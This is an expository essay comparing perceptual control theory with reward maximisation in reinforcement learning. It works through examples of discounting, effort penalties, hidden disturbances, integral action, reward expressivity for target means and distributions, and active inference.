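Powers agreed with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that consequences matter, but where Skinner had concluded that they control behaviour, Powers argued that organisms behave in order to control the consequences that affect them. On this view, a hungry rat senses too little food and presses the lever to correct this, and the food pellet doesn't strengthen the lever-pressing. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) adds that outsiders can control an organism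 only by controlling the means of satisfying its internal needs, as experimenters do when they keep a rat hungry.

This is a good objection to a theory in which every pellet has the same fixed value, but a much weaker one to drive-reduction reward, which also falls as the rat fills up.

Powers tried the approach on real data in *A Feedback Model for Behavior* (1971). In an earlier experiment by Verhave, rats got a shock unless they pressed a lever a set number of times, such as eight, within an interval that ranged from 15 seconds to 5 minutes. Powers modelled pressing as the rat's way of controlling what happened to it. He fitted the model to one rat, then predicted another's pressing rate in an altered experiment. His typical error was less than one press per minute, which is about as much as the original measurements varied.

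The rats' average pressing rate was always much faster than the timer required. Powers pointed out that their rate varied, so a rat that only just met the requirement on average would sometimes press too slowly. But an agent that weighed shocks against effort would press faster than necessary for the same reason. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a simple stimulus-response law than against reward maximisation.

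### Disturb it and see

The most useful part of Powers's theory may be its test for a controlled variable. The researcher guesses which variable the organism is controlling and applies a disturbance that would change it if unopposed. The researcher keeps the guess if the organism's actions cancel most of the expected effect, and rejects it if the variable changes as much as expected.

For example, a household thermostat may control the temperature of only part of the house. If someone opens a bedroom window, the bedroom may cool by 5 °C while the boiler does nothing. If an electric heater powerful enough to warm the hall by 3 °C warms it by only 0.2 °C because the boiler has cut back, the thermostat is controlling the hall's temperature. The bedroom's temperature may have been just as steady all winter, even though nothing was correcting it.

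*Living Control Systems*, a review of honey-bee behaviour, follows the psychologist Richard Marken in describing the knee-jerk reflex as control, though it seems a clear case of a stimulus causing a response. A doctor's tap on the tendon below a patient's knee stretches the thigh muscle beyond its resting length. The muscle contracts to resist the stretch and return to that length, which makes the leg kick.

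The test can mislead because variables often change together. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a moving target could be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the angle of the line joining them. Moving the target up changes both, so it can't show which one the person controls. Widening the horizontal gap between the cursor and target can show this, because the same vertical error then produces a smaller angle. The person's aim should get worse if they control the angle and stay the same if they control the distance.

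A marble in a bowl returns after a push without any controller, so a variable's return after a disturbance is not enough to show that an organism controls it. One has to find the action that opposes the disturbance and check that this action stops when the organism can no longer sense the variable. The same check distinguishes a setpoint for body weight from a settling point.

Ordinary observation is a poor substitute for this test. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone adjusting a shower, who turns the tap to control the water temperature they feel. It argues that people can misread others' intentions because they see the actions and not the perceptions those actions control.

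### The reply from reinforcement learning

A defender of reinforcement learning can accept most of this, because a trained regulator also acts on what it senses, not on reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems Applications*, a guide from the engineering software company MathWorks, the policy takes the place of the controller, and the learning algorithm receives the reward. But reward can explain why a regulator's gain is 0.618 instead of 0.3, or why it senses one variable and ignores another.

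Perceptual control theory explains how good controllers arise by a process called reorganisation. Johnson and colleagues describe this as a form of random-walk learning that improves performance. In the 1960 paper, the process works to minimise "intrinsic errors", deviations in the organism's basic needs. A search that keeps changing the controllers until a measure of deviation falls is very close to reinforcement learning with a level reward. The two theories differ much more over what happens during an action than over how the ability to perform it arises.

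### Comparisons on a task

Johnson and colleagues compared a perceptual controller with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) on a balancing task. The LQR minimises a quadratic cost, so it maximises a reward by design, though it did not learn from one. In simulation, the two moved to a new position about equally well. When the researchers pushed the cart with a force of 5 newtons for 1.5 seconds, the LQR took nearly 6 seconds to recover, while the cart hardly moved under the perceptual controller.

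They then tried both controllers on a two-wheeled Lego robot. The perceptual controller kept the tilt within about 2 degrees, while the LQR let it swing by about 5 degrees. The perceptual controller also recovered from pushes of more than 15 cm, although one recovery took over 25 seconds. On the robot, the researchers ran the full set of push tests only with the perceptual controller, because they could not repeat a push exactly.

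Johnson and colleagues tuned both controllers by hand and concede that better tuning might change the result. Another team's LQR had kept a similar robot within about 3 degrees. More fundamentally, the experiment compared two controller designs and couldn't show that only one of them maximised a reward. The perceptual controller contained a leaky integrator, which builds up a correction while an error persists, and the LQR had none. But engineers can add an integrator to an LQR, as Zanon and Bemporad do. Their theorem also implies that the perceptual controller, close to balance and treated as a linear law, is itself the optimal regulator for some quadratic cost.

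In *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (2021), Tauseef Gulrez and Warren Mansell compared a perceptual controller with published scores for deep reinforcement learning on Breakout and Pong. Their controller needed no training, while the learners needed a great deal. But they had built the tracking of ball and paddle by hand, so the controller started with the right variables to sense, which a learner has to discover from raw pixels and a score. The comparison therefore mostly measures how much work a designer can save a learner by knowing what to control.

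### Prices, conflicts and faulty sensors

Suppose we know that a heating unit has k = 0.5 because someone chose the best gain for ρ = 2. If the weight on effort, ρ, doubles, we can predict from the reward description that the next sensible adjustment will lower the gain to 0.39. We can't predict this from the rule u = −0.5x alone, because it includes the chosen gain but not the weight that led to it.

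A reward also specifies what to do when goals compete. If one room has two units that can both heat and cool, one set to 18 °C and the other to 22 °C, the room may settle at 20 °C with one unit cooling and the other heating at full power. Powers, Clark and McFarland describe human conflict in the same way, as two controllers making contradictory demands on a third. The third then behaves as if it had a compromise setpoint, while the first two stay close to their limits. An agent with a single reward that penalised energy use and distance from each target could hold the room at 20 °C without the units working against each other.

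The feedback description works better when a sensor is wrong. If sunlight makes a thermostat read 2 °C too high, the room will stay at 18 °C when the dial is set to 20 °C. If we base the reward on the room's real temperature, we will wrongly predict that the thermostat will correct this. Basing it on the sensor's reading gives the right prediction, but we can only do that if we know what the thermostat senses. The reliable way to find out is to disturb the possible variables one at a time, before trying to work out what the regulator would give up to keep any of them steady.

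## Where the best policy does not hold the target

An agent can follow the best possible policy for a reward that penalises deviation from a setpoint and still regulate poorly. If it discounts future reward heavily, it may let the variable diverge. If the reward also penalises effort, the agent may stop short of the setpoint. If something it can't observe keeps pushing the variable, it may never return to the setpoint. Each of these happens in single-variable systems simple enough to work out by hand.

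### A runaway state with the best possible score

Take a variable whose deviation doubles at every step unless something opposes it:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Each step costs x² + u², and γ discounts later costs. According to the online notes *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017), the example comes from *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017).

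The lowest possible discounted cost from x has the form Px², where P is a number that depends on γ. It must equal the cost of the present step plus γ times the lowest cost from the next state:

Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²]

Write q for γP. Setting the slope in u to zero gives u = −2qx/(1 + q), so every step multiplies the deviation by 2/(1 + q). Putting this u back into the equation gives

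q² + (1 − 5γ)q − γ = 0

At γ = 0.9, q is 3.74 and the multiplier is 0.42, so the deviation shrinks towards zero. At γ = 0.2, q is 0.447 and the multiplier is 1.38, so a deviation of 1 grows to 25 in ten steps. The multiplier equals 1 when q = 1, which happens at γ = 1/3. At or below that discount factor, the best policy never brings the variable back to the target.

The policy at γ = 0.2 does push in the right direction, but it pushes too weakly. Here is how it compares with other gains, starting from x = 1:

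| Gain k in u = −kx | Deviation multiplied each step by | Discounted cost at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.618 (the best) | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.42 |

Under the best gain, the squared deviation nearly doubles at each step, but its weight falls to a fifth of its previous value, so the total stays finite. Any gain that shrinks the deviation gives a total above 2.5, at least 12% more than the minimum.

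*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* shows that a discounted problem is equivalent to an undiscounted one with damped dynamics, in which √γ multiplies the system's coefficients. At γ = 0.2, the agent treats a variable that doubles at every step as one that shrinks by 11% per step on its own. Its policy is best for the damped system, but in the real one the theory guarantees only that the deviation grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step, which here is 2.24.

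Discounting causes this failure only when the action that is better in the long run has an immediate disadvantage. If effort carried no penalty, the best action would be u = −2x at any γ above zero, and the deviation would vanish in one step. The disadvantage can also be something other than effort. Suppose a castaway's thirst gives him a drive of 4, which will stay at 4 if he waits. Drinking seawater lowers it to 3 for one step, then raises it to 5 permanently. With γ below 0.5, drinking gives the lower discounted sum of drives, and drive-reduction reward favours the same choice.

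### How much patience is enough

Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, give a general condition in continuous time. Let V be the lowest discounted cost still to come, g the cost the agent is paying at this moment, and C the discount rate. Along the best path,

V′ = CV − g

V falls as the present cost g is incurred and rises as the remaining costs come closer and are discounted less. Overall, it falls as long as g is greater than CV. Gaitsgory and colleagues require that g be at least KV in every state and for every action, for some K greater than C. V then shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least K − C and serves as a Lyapunov function. With mild bounds that tie V to the distance from the target, the state converges to the target.

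In discrete time, the test is whether the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)V. In the doubling system at x = 1 and γ = 0.2, the present cost is 1.38 and the threshold is 1.79, so the test fails. At γ = 0.9, the cost is 3.49 and the threshold is 0.42, so it passes. At γ = 1/3, both are 2.

Gaitsgory and colleagues tested their method on a standard predator-prey model, in which the two populations cycle indefinitely without intervention. The controller could remove predators to try to bring both populations to fixed levels. It succeeded at all four discount rates they tried, from 0.1 to 1.0. They couldn't easily calculate in advance which rates would be safe, and they note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary.

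Postoyan and colleagues study nonlinear systems that move in steps. They prove that the best policy is "semiglobally practically" stable, with γ as the adjustable parameter. Roughly, for any region of starting states and any small margin around the target, there is a γ close enough to 1 that every path from the region is brought within the margin. This is weaker than convergence to the target, though they prove stronger results under stronger assumptions. *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to linear systems with random disturbances, where the question is whether the average squared deviation stays bounded or goes to zero.

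Giving more weight to the future does not always make the best policy a better regulator. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-variable system that settles without control. When the discount factor γ is below 0.02, the best policy hardly acts, and the system settles. When γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, the best policy makes the system unstable. Above 0.12, the best policy stabilises it again. An agent that ignored the future would therefore regulate this system better than one with γ in the middle range.

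The tests based on V can be conservative. In the same example, the test that compares V with the present cost certifies only values of γ from 0.97 up. De Brusse and colleagues found a looser test that works from 0.30. They also proved that adding a suitable quadratic term to V gives an exact test.

Raising γ is the obvious fix, but the learner then needs more data because it has to estimate rewards further in the future. Rewards 100 steps away matter at γ = 0.99 and hardly at all at 0.9. De Brusse and colleagues mention limited data as one reason to keep γ small. A learner can raise γ in stages, as in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*. The method in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) saves effort by learning to control only the unstable part of the system.

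Another repair leaves γ unchanged and restricts the choice to stabilising controllers. De Brusse and colleagues tried two ways of choosing one. The stabilising gain closest to the best gain had a cost less than 0.1% above the optimum at every γ. The gain that minimised a guaranteed upper bound on the cost was up to 30% worse. Requiring stability can therefore add almost nothing to the cost, but in the doubling system it added 12%. Either way, the designer has added a requirement that was not in the reward.

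### When staying at the target costs effort

Discounting plays no part in the next example:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + 1

The variable decays towards zero, but a constant push of 1 keeps raising it. Without any action from the agent, it settles at 2. The agent knows about the push, and each step again costs x² + u².

To hold x at any fixed level, the agent needs u = 0.5x − 1. The cost per step is then

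x² + (0.5x − 1)²

which is lowest at x = 0.4, where u = −0.8 and the cost is 0.8. Holding x at zero would need u = −1 and would cost 1. The best policy therefore leaves a steady-state offset of 0.4 for ever, by choice. Discounting makes it worse: the best resting point moves to 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and to 0.86 at γ = 0.5.

Reducing the weight on effort shrinks the offset without removing it. If the penalty is x² + ρu², the resting point is 2ρ/(4 + ρ), so a weight of 0.1 still leaves an offset of about 0.05. The offset remains because x² is almost flat near the target, so removing the last bit of deviation barely reduces the penalty. With absolute values, |x| + |u|, the penalty at rest is 1 + 0.5x for x between 0 and 2, and the best resting point is exactly zero. But if the weight on |u| rises above 2, the best policy switches abruptly to making no effort, and x rests at 2.

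Another fix is to penalise effort only when it differs from what the target requires. In Gaitsgory and colleagues' predator example, holding the populations at the chosen levels takes a constant control of 0.26, so the cost function contains (u − 0.26)², which is zero at the target. In the present system the cost function would be x² + (u + 1)², and the best resting point would be zero. But the designer has to know the required effort in advance. If the push rises to 1.5 and the reward stays the same, an offset of 0.2 returns.

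The reward can also penalise changes in u instead of its size. Steady effort then carries no penalty, so nobody has to know how much effort the target requires. But the agent has to observe its previous action, and it no longer has any reason to save energy.

Whether the offset of 0.4 is a fault depends on what u² stands for. If it represents the electricity bill, the owner of the cold store may be happy with a slightly warmer room. If an engineer added it only to stop the motor from jerking, the agent is giving up accuracy to reduce cooling effort, which was not the engineer's aim.

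### A push that the agent can't observe

In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the best undiscounted gain was 0.618. Now add a constant push of 1 that the agent doesn't observe. The variable stops moving when the correction equals the push:

0.618x = 1, so x = 1.62

This time the offset arises because the controller responds only to x and does nothing at x = 0, so it can't cancel the push there. The penalty on effort isn't the cause. Holding x still takes u = −1 wherever x is, so an undiscounted agent that knew about the push would hold x at exactly zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act on the world, gives the example of a robot driving up a slope. The robot needs a constant forward force to counter gravity, but a proportional controller produces force only while there is an error, so the robot climbs a little slower than it should.

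Training under a push of 1 would help only if the push never changed. The policy could learn to add −1 to every action, but without a push it would then be wrong by as much as before. If the push is sometimes 1 and sometimes −1, the right action at x = 0 is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, and no rule that depends only on the current x can give both.

Integral action solves this by accumulating past deviation. Let z be the running sum of x, and use

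u(t) = −0.618x(t) − 0.1z(t)

While x is positive, z keeps growing, and so does the correction. The system can settle only when z stops changing, which requires x = 0. By then z has reached 10, so the second term supplies the missing −1. Starting from zero, the deviation peaks at 1.43 after three steps, then falls to 0.32 after ten and 0.06 after fifteen. Any pair of gains that keeps the system stable and gives z some weight will remove the offset, whatever the size of the push.

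To hold a variable exactly at its target despite a certain kind of disturbance and small errors in the designer's description of the system, a feedback controller must contain something that can generate the same kind of signal by itself. This general rule is called the internal model principle. An integrator can generate a constant signal because its output stays constant when its input is zero. The enzymes that return *E. coli* to its usual tumbling rate work as an integrator. *Physical AI* explains that following an oscillating reference requires an oscillator of the same frequency inside the controller.

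A fading memory of past errors does not eliminate the offset. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), which applies feedback control to the internal activations of language models, proves this for a "leaky" integral, a running average that gradually discounts older errors. Once the system settles, this average equals the present error, so it acts like a little extra proportional gain. In the example above, a weight of 0.1 would cut the offset from 1.62 to 1.39. A larger weight would cut it further, but stability limits how large the weight can be.

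### Learned controllers on setpoint tasks

Experiments with reinforcement learning show offsets as well, though some of them have a more ordinary cause: the learner hasn't found the best policy.

The water-tank study by Zhang and colleagues is an early and extreme case. In simulation, the learner without the added proportional controller needed 20,000 to 25,000 samples to match that controller. On the real tanks it had 15,000 samples, one every two seconds, or a little over eight hours. After the first 5,000, it ran the pump at full power whatever the setpoint, and it was still doing so at the end. At full power, the random variation in its actions had almost no effect on the water level, so it learned nothing from new data. Zhang and colleagues stress that a conventional controller with integral action could have run these tanks well.

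Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) studied smaller errors in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*. They trained a simulated car to keep a set distance behind another car driving at constant speed. The reward penalised the squares of the spacing error, the control action and the rate of change of acceleration. They compared the learner with a numerical optimiser given the same reward.

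| Controller and reward | Final spacing error |
|---|---|
| Optimiser, quadratic | less than 0.001 mm |
| Learner, quadratic | 27 cm |
| Learner, absolute values | 0.3 cm |
| Learner, quadratic plus accumulated error | 0.7 or 0.9 cm |

The best policy for the quadratic reward thus has practically no offset. Following a car at constant speed requires no acceleration, so holding the target takes no effort. The learner stopped short of this policy, but it had little left to gain, scoring −9.24 against the optimiser's −9.12. With the weights that Wang and colleagues used, an error of 27 cm throughout the minute-long run lowers the quadratic score by only about 0.065, but would lower the absolute-value score by 3.6, giving the learner a much clearer signal. However, the absolute-value reward also produced sharp spikes in the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers would feel as jerks.

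Their own proposal adds a penalty on accumulated error. Summing the error from the start slowed training and sometimes stopped it from converging. One version therefore starts the sum only once the car should have settled, and the other gives later errors more weight. In a lane-change task, these versions cut the final error from 2.3 cm to less than half a millimetre, without large spikes.

This resembles integral action, except that the accumulated error appears only in the reward. The policy's only inputs are the present spacing error, relative speed and acceleration, so once training ends it has no running sum to respond to. A steady headwind that was absent from training could therefore leave an offset again, and the experiment didn't test for this.

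Other designs do give the policy an integral. Wang and colleagues describe work by Weber and others on power electronics that doubles the network's outputs, so that each one has a partner that feeds an integrator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) adds the accumulated tracking error to the state and trains its learners on the same quadratic cost that a conventional controller with integral action minimises. This gives the learner one more variable to explore for each quantity it has to hold at its target.

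### Memory, false targets and full pumps

In every example above, the agent's best policy would hold the target if the agent had the right discount factor, the right effort penalty and enough information. A defender of reward maximisation can therefore reply that none of these cases counts against it. But because the result depends on these conditions, knowing that an agent maximises a deviation-based reward isn't enough to predict that it will regulate well.

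For the hidden push, the reply leads back to integral action. Suppose the agent remembers its last state and action. Since it knows that x(t) should equal x(t−1) + u(t−1), it can attribute any difference to the push and cancel it:

u(t) = −0.618x(t) − [x(t) − x(t−1) − u(t−1)]

After the push first moves x to 1, the deviation falls to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06, much faster than with the running sum. This rule has no explicit integral, but each new action starts from the previous one, so at rest the rule reduces to 0.618x = 0. It therefore acts as an integrator, as the internal model principle requires. It still removes the offset if the motor delivers only 80% of its expected force.

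Because the rule reacts quickly, it is sensitive to noise. If the sensor misreads x by 0.5, the rule treats the whole error as a push, and the action is off by 0.81 instead of 0.31. A learner would also have to discover the rule. If every training run is free of pushes, remembering earns no extra reward, so training does not favour the rule. The designer has to foresee the push and vary it from run to run.

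*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a second controller that gives it "fake goals". If the target is 0 and the policy settles at 1.62, the controller changes the goal to −1.62, and the policy then settles at 0. If the policy moved only half as far as the goal did, each correction would halve the remaining offset. The method works only if the trained policy is stable and its output follows changes in the target reliably enough, including for targets that may have been rare in training.

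Accumulating error also causes trouble when the actuator reaches its limit. If the running-sum controller's action can't exceed 0.8 in either direction and the push of 1 lasts for 20 steps, the deviation climbs to 5, and the sum keeps growing although the controller can't push any harder. When the push stops, the sum is so large that the controller keeps pushing down long after x has passed zero, and x reaches −7.4 before it turns back. Engineers call this windup. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the actuator is at its limit, which the controller can do only if it has information about where that limit is.

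## Targets that are averages or distributions

The targets so far have been values to hold at each moment, but some targets apply only over a longer period. A person who aims to eat 2,000 kilocalories a day on average can eat 2,500 on Saturday and make up for it on Sunday. A target distribution sets the share of time a system should spend in each state, as when an animal has to sleep for a fifth of its life. A reward that works well for a setpoint can fail completely for an average or a distribution.

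### A mean that every choice misses

Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, and its choices should have a long-run mean of 0.5. Alternating between 0 and 1 achieves this exactly. If the agent gets a level reward with a setpoint of 0.5 and the squared deviation as the drive, it receives −0.25 at every step, because both choices are 0.5 away from the setpoint. Drive-reduction reward is always zero, because the drive never changes. Under either reward, an agent that always chooses 1 gets the same return as one that alternates.

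If m is the share of 1s, the average squared deviation splits into two parts:

0.25 = (m − 0.5)² + m(1 − m)

The first part measures how far the mean is from its target, and the second is the variance of the choices. Moving the mean m towards 0.5 lowers the first part and raises the second by the same amount, so the reward penalises the agent for the variation it needs to hit the target.

Changing the rewards for 1 and 0 can't make a mean of 0.5 better than every other mean. If each 1 gives a reward of r₁ and each 0 gives r₀, the average reward at mean m is m r₁ + (1 − m) r₀, which is linear in m. If r₁ and r₀ differ, the average is highest when the agent always makes the choice with the larger reward. If they are equal, every mean gives the same average reward.

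Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. They describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to visit each state and take each action there. For any fixed reward, the average reward is a linear function of these frequencies. They consider goals of minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the frequencies, such as (m − 0.5)². For some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies, because every fixed reward has at least one best policy that never chooses at random, while some goals can only be met by a policy that does. Visiting all states as evenly as possible, for example, can require random choices.

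The result depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the agent's previous choice, a reward of 1 for switching and 0 for repeating makes alternating between 0 and 1 the best policy, which meets the target mean of 0.5. Repeating the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 forever also meets the target but gets only half as much reward, so the reward favours alternation over other ways of meeting the target.

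### Tasks that no reward on the present state can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward used to convey it. One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies, and the reward should then give each of them a higher return than any other policy. The reward must be Markov, which means it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They prove that for some tasks, no Markov reward gives the acceptable policies higher returns than all the others.

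In one example, an agent has two states, left and right, and two actions. It should use each action in exactly one state. To see why no reward works, suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Action 1 gives x more reward than action 2 in the left state, and y more in the right state.

| Action in left state | Action in right state | Acceptable? | Extra reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
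| 1 | 2 | Yes | x |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | y |
| 1 | 1 | No | x + y |
| 2 | 2 | No | 0 |

The two acceptable policies earn a combined x + y, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than each of the unacceptable ones. When the states alternate, the task amounts to choosing action 1 half the time, which is the target mean of 0.5 again, for an agent that doesn't choose at random. Abel and colleagues don't present this as a problem about averages.

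Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If its state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks under nearly all the conditions they tried. These tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, provided the designer knows the environment.

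A designer can also use several rewards without adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. In the example with two states, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and the designer could require each to make up at least half of the total. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can't represent goals that have no common scale. Separate rewards may also suit those goals. With several rewards, however, the agent is no longer maximising one number.

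### Which assumption fails

These examples seem to refute Sutton and Barto's hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which goals the hypothesis holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observed and did, in order. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

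Four of the axioms come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The fifth is new and concerns time. Roughly, if we add the same first step to two histories, the difference in value between them may stay the same or shrink, but it can't change sign, and if it was zero it stays zero. The factor by which it shrinks is the discount factor, which can vary from step to step.

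A target mean breaks the fifth axiom. A history that contains only a 0 and a history that contains only a 1 are equally far from a mean of 0.5, so the agent should be indifferent between them. Adding the same first step, a 0, to both makes the agent prefer the second, because 0, 1 hits the target and 0, 0 misses it.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an agent wants a high total reward with little variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is exactly 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but an agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't follow that policy. They say that adding the missing information to the state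 solves the problem.

Giving an agent more memory does not always make a target expressible as a reward. Suppose an agent chooses only once, and we want it to choose 0 and 1 with equal probability. Choosing 0 for certain is then as bad as choosing 1 for certain. The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either. Our goal breaks this axiom because it ranks the coin toss higher, and memory cannot help because the agent has no past choices to remember. A target for the average of one long history can therefore be easier to express as a reward than a target for the probabilities of a single choice.

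### Adding the running total to the state

For the long-run mean, we can add up the deviations of past choices:

z = (a₁ − 0.5) + (a₂ − 0.5) + …

Here a₁ is the first choice, a₂ the second and so on. If z stays within fixed bounds, the mean must approach 0.5, because its deviation from 0.5 is z divided by the number of steps. So we can include z in the agent's state and give the agent a reward of −z² at every step. If the agent alternates between its choices, z moves between 0.5 and 0, and the average penalty is 0.125. If it always chooses 1, both z and the penalty grow without limit.

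This is a level reward with a setpoint of zero, applied to a new variable, the running sum used in integral action.

The new reward is stricter than the original target. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 has the right mean, but z falls as low as −1 and the average penalty is 0.375. A target on the long-run mean alone is loose, since an agent could choose 1 for a million steps and correct the balance later. Someone has to decide how far the total may drift in the meantime.

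Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a running total to give agents a wide range of goals. They call it the "stock". It starts at a value that the user picks, and each reward adds to it. If future rewards are discounted, the stock is also divided by γ after every step, which keeps it on the same scale as the rewards still to come:

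c(t+1) = [c(t) + r(t+1)]/γ

Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that should collect exactly three apples. Each apple adds an undiscounted reward of 1 to the agent's stock, and the goal is to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. If the stock starts at −3, the best policy is to collect three apples and stop. If it starts at −2, the same trained agent should collect two. An agent that maximised its total reward would collect as many apples as it could. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to reach various specified scores in the video game Pong, where reinforcement learners are usually trained to win by as much as possible.

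They include homeostatic regulation among their applications, describing it as keeping a list of returns near a target and citing Keramati and Gutkin. Suppose each "reward" is the change in one of the body's variables. An animal short of 3 units of water starts with a stock of −3, and each unit it drinks adds 1. Without discounting, the stock equals the animal's current deviation from its target. The amount of water in a body is already a running total of what has gone in and out, so an animal that can sense its water level doesn't need a separate record of every drink.

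Bowling and colleagues describe a more general method that needs only the first four axioms. It assigns every possible history h a utility u(h) and defines the reward for a step as the utility after it minus the utility before it. This has the same form as drive-reduction reward, with the utility of the whole history replacing the negative of the drive. The disadvantage is that the reward may depend on the entire history, although for a target mean it is enough to keep track of the total so far and the number of steps.

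### A reward that changes with the agent's record

Zahavy and colleagues instead leave the agent's state alone and change the reward during training. Their method is a game between two algorithms. One is an ordinary reinforcement learner. The other tracks how often the learner has visited each state and taken each action, and raises the reward for under-represented behaviour.

In the case of the target mean, let M be the average share of 1s over all rounds so far. One version of the method pays

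−2(M − 0.5)

for every 1 and nothing for every 0. If the learner always chooses 1 in the first round, M is 1 and the payment falls to −1. In the second round it always chooses 0, which brings M to 0.5 and the payment to zero. Both choices now earn the same. If it goes back to 1 in the third round, M rises to 0.67 and the payment falls to −0.33, so it chooses 0 in the fourth. The swings in M get smaller as the rounds add up.

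Zahavy and colleagues prove that, if both algorithms learn well enough, the average of the learner's policies converges to a solution, though the individual policies may not. In this example, each policy makes the same choice for a whole round, and only the mixture of policies has a mean near 0.5.

The learner's reward here is the output of a proportional controller acting on M, so the whole system looks like a regulator with a setpoint for M, even though the learner viewed alone looks like a reward maximiser.

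### Drive as surprise

A distribution can also serve as the starting point for a theory of behaviour. Karl Friston's free energy principle describes living things as systems that keep themselves in the states that are typical of their kind. If p(s) is the probability of finding such a creature in state s, the surprise of that state is

−ln p(s)

"Surprise" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a feeling. An animal might not observe its state directly, so in this theory it minimises free energy, a quantity it can calculate and that is never lower than the surprise of what it senses.

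Surprise can serve as a drive. Suppose a healthy person's temperature follows a bell curve around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The surprise at temperature T, relative to its value at 37 °C, is 2(T − 37)², which is 2 at 38 °C and 8 at 39 °C. A narrower bell curve would give a steeper drive. Unlike the drive based on the chance of surviving the next hour, this one depends on how often healthy people have a given temperature.

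Active inference is a theory of action based on this principle. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions, and chooses actions that should keep it in its preferred states. It needs no separate reward signal because the target distribution already specifies its preferences.

A well-known objection is that an animal that wants to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected would happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what kind of creature is in the room. Staying there would be very surprising for a human, because a person who stayed would become hungry and thirsty, and people are rarely found starving in the dark.

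This answers the objection, but the target distribution p now has to explain everything that a reward or a setpoint otherwise would. The person leaves the room because p gives starvation a low probability. The theory is testable if we estimate p from how healthy animals live and then use it to predict what one of them will do in a new situation. But if we adjust p to fit whatever the animal does, the theory fits every animal, much like the trivial reward that makes any regulator optimal.

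### Matching a distribution

Even with the right p, minimising surprise can lead to odd behaviour. Imagine an animal that should spend 80% of its time awake and 20% asleep. The surprise is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for being awake and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for being asleep. If the animal simply minimises its average surprise, it should never sleep, for an average of 0.22. Following the target exactly gives an average of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, which is more than twice as high. (In a real animal, tiredness would be part of the state, and staying awake would soon lead to very surprising levels of it.)

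The cause is the same as before. Average surprise is a straight line in the share of time spent awake, so it is lowest at one end. To make the target itself the best outcome, we need to subtract the entropy, a measure of how evenly the time is spread over the states. For a state with share q, it adds up −q ln q. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target distribution:

divergence = average surprise − entropy

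| Share of time awake | Average surprise | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The divergence is zero only when the shares match the target, and positive everywhere else.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines expected free energy for an agent that can observe its state. The expected free energy of a sequence of actions is the divergence of the agent's predicted distribution over future states from its target distribution. The agent prefers sequences with a low divergence.

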